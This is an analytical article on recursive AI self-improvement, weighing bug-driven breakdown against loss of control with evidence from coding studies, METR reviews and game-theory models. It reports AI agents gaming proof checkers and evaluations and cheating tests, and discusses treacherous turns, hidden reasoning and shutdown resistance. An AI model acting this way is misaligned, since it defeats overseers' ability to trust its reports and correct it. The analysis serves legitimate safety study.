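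In Philipp's project, proof eliminated many kinds of fault, and ordinary tests caught two that remained. The project's agents wrote software for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer securely, and swapped two items in the formula for making encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the formula. When the software communicated with OpenSSH, an independent program, the two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed. In FrodoKEM, the agents wrote an encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, and tests with published answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

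AI agents may also weaken what they have to prove. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't complete a proof, it told the checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents began to exclude pieces of code from verification. Philipp couldn't ban that outright, because some code legitimately has to be excluded. In *Vero*, the automatic grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unproved specifications as attempts to cheat. A proof gate therefore has to prevent the AI from changing the specification or the list of permitted assumptions.

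### What nobody can yet specify

Many of the parts that matter in the bug argument are ordinary code, so a developer could prove that the gate always runs the original test suite, that the agent can't edit the gate, and that restoring an old version recovers it exactly. Such proofs would prevent some of the faults that could turn steadily accumulating errors into a cascade. They would hold however fast the AI wrote new code, as long as it could change those parts only with a new proof.

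People have also proved properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a sharp turn to the right. Engineers could state this property because the network's inputs are a few measurements, such as distance, angle and speed.

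No one has written a comparable specification for a language model that "behaves as intended". A rule that the model must never help anyone write malicious software would need precise definitions of "malicious software" and "help" that cover every possible conversation. This is difficult partly because a script that backs up its owner's files can also be used by an intruder to steal them. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, which would have caught the errors in SSH and FrodoKEM. But those standards already gave exact rules in prose, and no equally exact text exists for good behaviour.

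A developer could prove something narrower, such as that a filter blocks every output containing a certain string. But that property is a proxy, and a system could satisfy it perfectly while drifting in every other respect. Proving the training code correct wouldn't rule out harmful habits in the model either, because correct code can still produce them if the data or the reward encourages them.

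So if the worry is about a model's goals and judgement, the evidence best supports the claim that verification covers the wrong thing. SE-Agent began to accept more harmful requests after saving notes on ordinary programming tasks, which could have happened even if the software that stored the notes worked exactly as specified.

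## What is seen where AI already writes the code

Hardly any of the code that AI writes today comes with a proof that it is correct. Programmers and other AI systems test and review it, and companies then put it into products that millions of people use. The amount is growing fast. According to Anthropic, programmers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the software platform GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

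AI companies also use AI-written code to build their next models. People still set the goals and step in when something breaks, so this falls short of recursive self-improvement. But it happens on a far larger scale than any of the experiments.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once, run commands and test its own work. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured what happened to open-source projects whose programmers started using it. They searched GitHub for the files that give Cursor's agent its standing instructions, and took the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 suitable projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects with similar recent activity and the same main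 programming language, but no sign of Cursor.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose an automatic code checker gives 100 warnings about a typical project in each group. A year later, it gives 143 for the project that adopted Cursor and 110 for the other. Without Cursor, the first project would presumably also have reached 110, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 30% increase (143/110). This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. He et al. found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption.

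| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (could be chance) |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

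Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code. In a second analysis, which tracked how size, speed and quality affected one another from month to month, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. AI seems to have increased the amount of code more than the number of problems per line. In the earlier model of fault growth, more code would mean more new faults in each generation, but that alone can't cause a cascade.

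The warnings are a rough guide to faults, because a checker flags some suspicious patterns that are harmless and misses faults that don't fit a pattern. Complex code can also work well, as SlopCodeBench showed.

He and colleagues also found that when a project's code became more complex, programmers added fewer lines in the following month. They describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which fast work produces messy code that slows later work. But the slowdown also limits how much new messy code programmers add. This effect is more consistent with the prediction that self-improvement would stall than with the prediction that failures would escalate.

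Rising complexity slowed the projects too little to explain why the gain in speed vanished. By the study's estimate, complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel the benefit of Cursor, but it rose by 42%. A likelier explanation is that many programmers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The projects did keep some of the extra speed in months when programmers were still editing their instructions to Cursor.

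Projects that choose Cursor may differ from others in ways that matching can't remove. A team might adopt it just as it starts an ambitious expansion, which would make the code more complex with or without AI. Other AI tools also complicate the comparison. At least one may have been used in 382 of the 806 projects, and programmers in the comparison group may have used some without leaving a trace. But the effects on quality were larger in projects where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor were the cause.

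At least half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to companies with professional testers. The models of 2024 and early 2025 were also much weaker than today's.

### Surveys and a trial that lost its comparison group

Google's DORA research programme surveys technology workers each year about how their teams deliver software. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput, the rate at which teams release changes, and a 7.2% drop in stability, which depends on how often a release fails or needs urgent repair. In the 2025 report, with nearly 5,000 respondents, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

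These are correlations between workers' answers about themselves and their teams. A team with unstable software might turn to AI for help, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did no harm. Google sells AI coding tools, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the instability.

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, which avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

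METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who stayed were probably those who benefited least from AI, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble timing developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier.

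Researchers face the same difficulty in finding out whether AI-written software has more faults. As fewer programmers work without AI, there is less code written without AI to compare it with.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had technical failures within about a week, which led to conspiracy theories online. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. The FAA's network failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers.

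Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect caused trouble only when a later server upgrade failed. The bug argument concerns silent faults like this one, introduced by a repair, but Microsoft said the outage didn't stem from AI.

AI did play an indirect part in the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch security flaws that AI had found. Many organisations face the same rush. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the main difficulty is now patching flaws fast enough rather than finding them.

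The patches can introduce new flaws. At the rate measured in the earlier study of security fixes written by Claude models, ten thousand fixes would include 1,500 to 2,200 that created a new problem. Rushing would presumably raise that rate, but waiting gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws.

A cluster of outages doesn't show that software is becoming less reliable. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, when AI agents still wrote very little code. To detect a trend, researchers would need to count comparable failures over several years and allow for the growing number of systems that can fail.

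### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its most detailed account of AI-written code inside an AI company. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public at the time. This gave it a commercial reason to present Claude as highly productive, although Anthropic's article also warns about the dangers and asks for an option to slow AI development.

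The claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026 refers to lines merged into the main codebase. Other programs generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code. Engineers still directed and reviewed much of Claude's work. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic's evidence that the code works includes Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, based partly on whether the engineer had needed to correct anything. A session with a bug that neither the engineer nor the judging model noticed would therefore count as a success.

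Many employees thought that Claude's code was harder for another engineer to understand and extend than human code in late 2025, and about as easy by mid-2026, though not all employees agreed.

The best evidence that AI can reduce faults comes from maintenance. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. In the fault-growth model, quick repairs like these raise r, the share of faults removed.

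The figures don't show whether Claude's repairs keep up with new faults. Anthropic doesn't report how many defects its code contains, how many changes it has had to reverse, or how often a repair causes another fault. AI companies in general have published little about defect rates in the code they use to build their models.

Some employees have trouble following what happens in the codebase. One told colleagues about "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". This is a single comment, but a programmer who doesn't understand the code will find it harder to judge a proposed fix.

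### An automated reviewer

Before a change can enter Anthropic's codebase, an automated Claude reviewer now checks it for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, the company concluded that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users.

That result is useful because those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time. But the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and a reviewer that flags too much correct code wastes engineers' time or leads them to ignore its warnings.

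The result may not hold for the code that Claude writes now. Anthropic presents the test as a case of Claude catching mistakes that excellent human engineers had missed. When Claude reviews its own code, it can have the same blind spots it had when writing it, and the earlier studies of AI-written tests found that such shared blind spots matter. Anthropic could check this by repeating the analysis on recent incidents and reporting the results separately for code written by people and by Claude.

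The growing volume of code makes the review more important. Suppose 12 faults per quarter in an engineer's code used to get past the old checks. With eight times as much code and the same number of faults per line, 96 would get past them, whether or not the extra lines were useful. If the automated reviewer caught a third of these, 64 would remain. To get back to 12, faults per line would have to fall to about a fifth of their old level, or other checks would have to improve.

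Human reviewers can't easily compensate. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as engineers produce more code. The company can let changes wait, hire more reviewers or rely more on AI review. Waiting protects quality but slows development, while relying on Claude gives the same model more control over both the code and its approval.

### How much faster the research goes

Writing code faster speeds up a project only as far as the other work allows, a principle called Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes up 60% of a project and AI makes that part eight times faster. The project now takes 40% + 60%/8, or 47.5%, of its original time, so it is about 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Other work, including review, would take up most of the shortened project, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to cut that work.

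In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much Mythos Preview increased their output compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence for such a speedup "extremely limited". In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

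According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to examine its research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, an index that combines results from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

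The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

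*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work.

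Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, a pace now 1.9 times the old one would have been about 1.2 times without AI. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

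Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed which important evidence was missing. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

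Public and private accounts had already differed in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup exceeded a factor of two, but said its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

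In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic's models have been improving faster. This acceleration is evidence against the claim that AI-written faults would quickly halt AI development. But it covers only about a year and a small number of models, and people were repairing faults throughout. In the model of fault growth described earlier, a process heading for a cascade had 126 faults after ten generations, while one with steady growth had 100. A developer could easily miss that difference at first.

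Test scores also can't rule out hidden damage, such as the decline in safety in several of the self-improvement experiments. Even ability is becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in a later METR post on the skills that matter for AI research.

### Research with a fixed target

Claude does very well when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures don't represent speedups in real training, because the starting program left a lot of room for improvement.

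In another test, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, much as some self-improving agents improved on the tasks used to guide them but little on others.

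Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

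### Research without a fixed target

Open-ended research also requires someone to decide which experiments would answer the question and when to abandon an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work.

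Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems, including four rented computers that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

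The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, often similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers fell short of the agents' own standards.

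An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, AI reviewers could screen automated research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers would have to include some good papers to test whether AI reviewers can recognise good work.

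The agents did not hide or misrepresent their results. When one agent's main finding appeared to reverse, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Not all agents are this honest. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI altered evaluation settings on the company's own computers.

The study covered only two research questions and five runs, including two early trials, so it can't give a reliable failure rate. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But when another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the tasks with different software, it failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or scaffold.

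In Anthropic's data on research judgement, models could often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but they would also have replaced many good decisions with worse ones. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

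Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. It thinks most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If so, weak judgement would slow self-improvement but not stop it. But somebody still has to decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and Anthropic says people are still better at both.

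## What people fear from recursive self-improvement, and who disagrees

Much of the fear of recursive self-improvement is about what would happen if AI took over the research decisions that people still make. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic helped write GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and years of progress might happen in months.

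They don't think this is certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they name several things that could prevent it, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

### Speed, goals, power and malfunction

One fear is that AI would change too fast for people to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and needs three months to test each one for dangerous behaviour. If development became ten times faster and testing didn't, the company would build about five newer models before it finished testing one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to twenty times faster. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI's abilities could advance faster than safety research,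 discussion inside the company, and society's capacity to understand and respond. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of the same danger.

People also fear that an AI's goals would drift a little with each successor, until the latest version works towards something nobody chose. The misevolution experiments found small changes of this kind, with agents becoming less safe as they got better at their tasks.

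A third fear is about power. Suppose one company starts self-improvement three months before its rival and becomes ten times faster. In those three months it makes as much progress as it used to in two and a half years. GovAI's paper warns that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict, and that the lead itself could weaken checks and balances within and between countries.

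Finally, a self-improving system could malfunction. A fault in the software that runs a power grid could cause a blackout even if no person or AI had that goal. Lanier expected failures like this to protect people from superintelligent machines, but such failures could also hurt the people who depend on the software.

Fixing bugs wouldn't remove all of these dangers. Flawless code would prevent many malfunctions, but it could make a lead in AI more dangerous, because the leader's AI would do exactly what its owner asked.

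### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", wrote in the 2000s about a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. In a 2008 blog post he argued that such a system would probably either stall quickly or improve explosively. The table shows why, using the example of a system that gains 10 points in its first generation.

| Each gain compared with the one before | Total after 10 generations | Total after 50 generations |
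|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 500 |
| 110% | 159 | 11,639 |

Steady progress requires the percentage to stay very close to 100, which Yudkowsky thought would be an unlikely coincidence. But the percentage can change, because a company can buy more computers when its progress slows and may run out of them when its progress speeds up. Steady progress could therefore last longer than the table suggests.

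The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) why the result of recursive self-improvement might be dangerous. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reduces the argument to three premises: a highly capable system could have any goal, good or bad; certain subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal; and it is hard to give an AI the goals people want it to have. In Bostrom's best-known example, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI resists being switched off, because it would then make fewer paper clips, and eventually takes the planet apart for metal.

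Improving itself would help an AI that cares only about paper clips make more of them, and so would keeping that goal. Yudkowsky compares this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The AI would likewise avoid changing its goal.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore predict loss of control rather than breakdown. An AI that programs better than people should also be better at removing bugs, but it would have no reason to repair a wrong goal, because nothing would be wrong by that goal's standard. The danger doesn't require the goal to drift, since the original mistake could pass unchanged through every generation. This reasoning applies less clearly to language models, which don't have a single goal written in their code.

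Some researchers think the danger is close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Why goal faults may outlast ability faults

A fault that makes an AI worse at programming lowers its test scores, so developers notice it, but a fault in its goals may not affect those scores at all. The bug argument nonetheless assumes that all faults are equally likely to get past testing.

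Suppose a company considers 1,000 possible successors to its current model. Two hundred have an ability fault that makes them worse at programming, and 50 have a goal fault, such as a willingness to deceive users to get a task done. The two kinds of fault occur independently. The gate tests programming thoroughly but barely tests honesty, so it catches 95% of the ability faults and 10% of the goal faults. Among the candidates it accepts, the share with an ability fault drops from 20% to about 1%, while the share with a goal fault drops only from 5% to about 4.5%.

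Selection can also favour a goal fault. Suppose one candidate in 20 would cheat on the tests, and cheating candidates always outscore honest ones. If the company tests 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 64% chance of keeping a cheat. If it tests 100, the chance is over 99%, so a larger search makes the problem worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar on a small scale when one of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker relied on.

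Salib describes a goal fault that training hid completely. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment to open locked chests. Each chest required a key, but the AI earned rewards only for opening chests. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was the right strategy. An AI that valued keys for their own sake could therefore score just as well as one that cared only about chests. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

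*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* presents evidence that automating AI research will speed up work on AI's abilities much more than work on alignment. One likely reason is that an AI can test thousands of ideas against a programming score, while nobody has an equally good score for whether a model's goals are right.

If this argument is correct, testing makes a breakdown less likely but does little to prevent loss of control. Tests keep removing the faults that would have stopped the process, and the systems that pass are capable but have hidden defects.

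### Can developers test for safety too?

Developers can add safety tests to the gate. Measurements in the misevolution study revealed the decline in safety, and a single test with spare keys showed what the chest-opening AI had learned. Users also complain about some goal faults, such as when an assistant lies to them or deletes their files.

But safety is harder to measure than ability, partly because rare failures matter so much. A few hundred tasks can give a good estimate of a model's average programming score. To be 95% confident that a model does something harmful less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. If people then use the model a million times a day, it could still do something harmful almost 1,000 times a day.

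A system can also fake good behaviour more easily than ability. An AI with bad goals might pass a safety test by pretending to have good ones, but it can't pass a chess test without playing well. Bostrom called one version of this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once people can no longer control it.

Reading an AI's written reasoning might expose the pretence. In a story from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this fails because the AI's thoughts turn into something like a different language, which the safeguards meant to detect bad thoughts don't recognise.

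Testers also have to know what to look for. Conitzer doubts that anyone clearly anticipated several of the safety failures that have appeared in leading models over the last two years. One of his examples is "self-jailbreaking", described by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, in which training a model on harmless reasoning problems has the side effect that it starts reasoning around its safety rules.

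### Can capable AI find the faults?

AI already finds many bugs that people miss, and more capable systems could also search for faults in a model's goals, for example by inventing situations that tempt it to cheat. People could check any fault the searching AI found by reproducing the situation, but they would have to trust its report if it found nothing. That is a serious weakness if the searching AI has the same fault as the model it examines, or a reason to protect that model.

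Some researchers want to go further and let AI do all the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes AI's help but calls full automation of alignment "a contradiction in terms". If people hand over the whole job, building the AI that takes over is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing which dangers that AI will face. He thinks an automated process would be better than nothing, but compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football.

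Requiring human approval may not help much either. Conitzer compares the human approver to a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail after an opaque program has labelled the person high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to simple programs in familiar cases, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment of an even more capable AI.

The claim that goal faults last longer is convincing for systems that select only for ability, as most of the self-improving agents in the earlier experiments did. It is less certain for a company that tests safety as thoroughly as ability and rejects models that fail. Such a company could still miss faults it hadn't thought of and models that behave well only during tests.

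### Conitzer on what might happen

In October 2026 Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His working group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security flaws in ordinary software to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

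Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might stall. Among people who imagined it continuing, some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that would hack computers and prove theorems more easily but stay mostly digital. Others pictured AI that ran factories and built robots while still reasoning in ways people could follow.

He also describes AI that understands the world in terms people can't grasp. Even if it consulted people, they couldn't give useful answers. He compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. A dog can show whether it prefers dinner or a walk, but it has no idea what either country is like.

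Better computer security would help in the first of these futures but might do little in the last. Conitzer doesn't predict which will happen and isn't sure who has thought carefully about the question. He concludes that nobody can call recursive self-improvement safe while people understand the risks so poorly. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that a disaster is likely.

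### Whether to start when a rival may

People at the event also discussed whether a company or country should start recursive self-improvement if a rival might. Conitzer models this as a two-player game. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each self-improvement process causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up, each player expects damage of 2r when both start. The table shows the payoff for one player, "you".

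| Does the damage add up? | r | Both start | Only you start | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Yes | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| No | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When r is 0.25 or 0.75, starting is better for you whatever the rival does. If both players start, both gain at 0.25, but at 0.75 both end up with −0.5 when they could have had 0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. When r is 1.5 and the damage adds up, starting hurts you whatever the rival does, so even a completely selfish player should hold back. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 0.5 and 1. Conitzer reports that most people at the event would have put r well above 1.5.

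The last row assumes that a second process adds no further damage. This would be true if self-improvement always ended in disaster or never did, whoever started it. Under this assumption, your best choice is to hold back if the rival does, but if the rival starts, you may as well start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and Salib suggested in 2024 that the race to develop AI might be one.

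Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well do the same, because if the house is flammable it will burn down anyway. He thinks habit could lead them into this absurd situation. Perhaps they always used tiny, harmless candles and carried on when the shop had only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they always have.

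Two rivals in a Stag Hunt have no reason to break an agreement if they trust each other to hold back, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each gains by cheating, so they also need a way to detect and punish it.

Which game is more realistic depends partly on the kind of danger. Malfunctions would tend to add up, because each new system could fail in its own way. If the danger is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals, a second such AI may add less, since the first could be enough for a catastrophe. Conitzer thinks reality is probably somewhere between the two games. With r at 1.5, a player whose rival has already started should hold back only if the player's own process would add more than two thirds as much damage as the rival's.

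Conitzer's model is very simple. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different game to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and it lists limitations that also apply to Conitzer's model. Both games have only two players, who each choose once. Real rivals can watch each other and change their minds, and a government may care more about staying in power than about its country's long-term interests.

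### What the doubters doubt

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that often appear together. The first is that AI will soon automate most AI research and dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and the third is that those systems will radically transform the world soon afterwards. A person can accept one prediction and reject the next.

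According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that research will be fully automated, which could make AI harder to understand and control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The same disagreement appears in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His organisation later published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have AI train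 and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help build their successors, but predicts roughly linear progress rather than an explosion. An explosion would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three.

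Much of the friction arises because AI can only optimise narrow targets. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He remembers similar excitement when he was a doctoral student about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, and says it never changed his job.

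Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. The agents are also so similar that they tend to try the same solutions. And people will still argue over which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

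Lambert therefore predicts that models will keep improving, but more slowly than in an explosion. He uses "lossy" to mean a loss of efficiency, not copies that get worse each time, like the photocopies in the blog post discussed earlier.

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which doesn't fit a straight line. The finding could still fit Lambert's broader view if AI tools have raised the speed of research once and it now stays constant, which is the kind of gain he expects from automated engineering. An explosion would require the speed to keep rising, and one measured acceleration isn't enough to tell a one-time increase from a continuing one.

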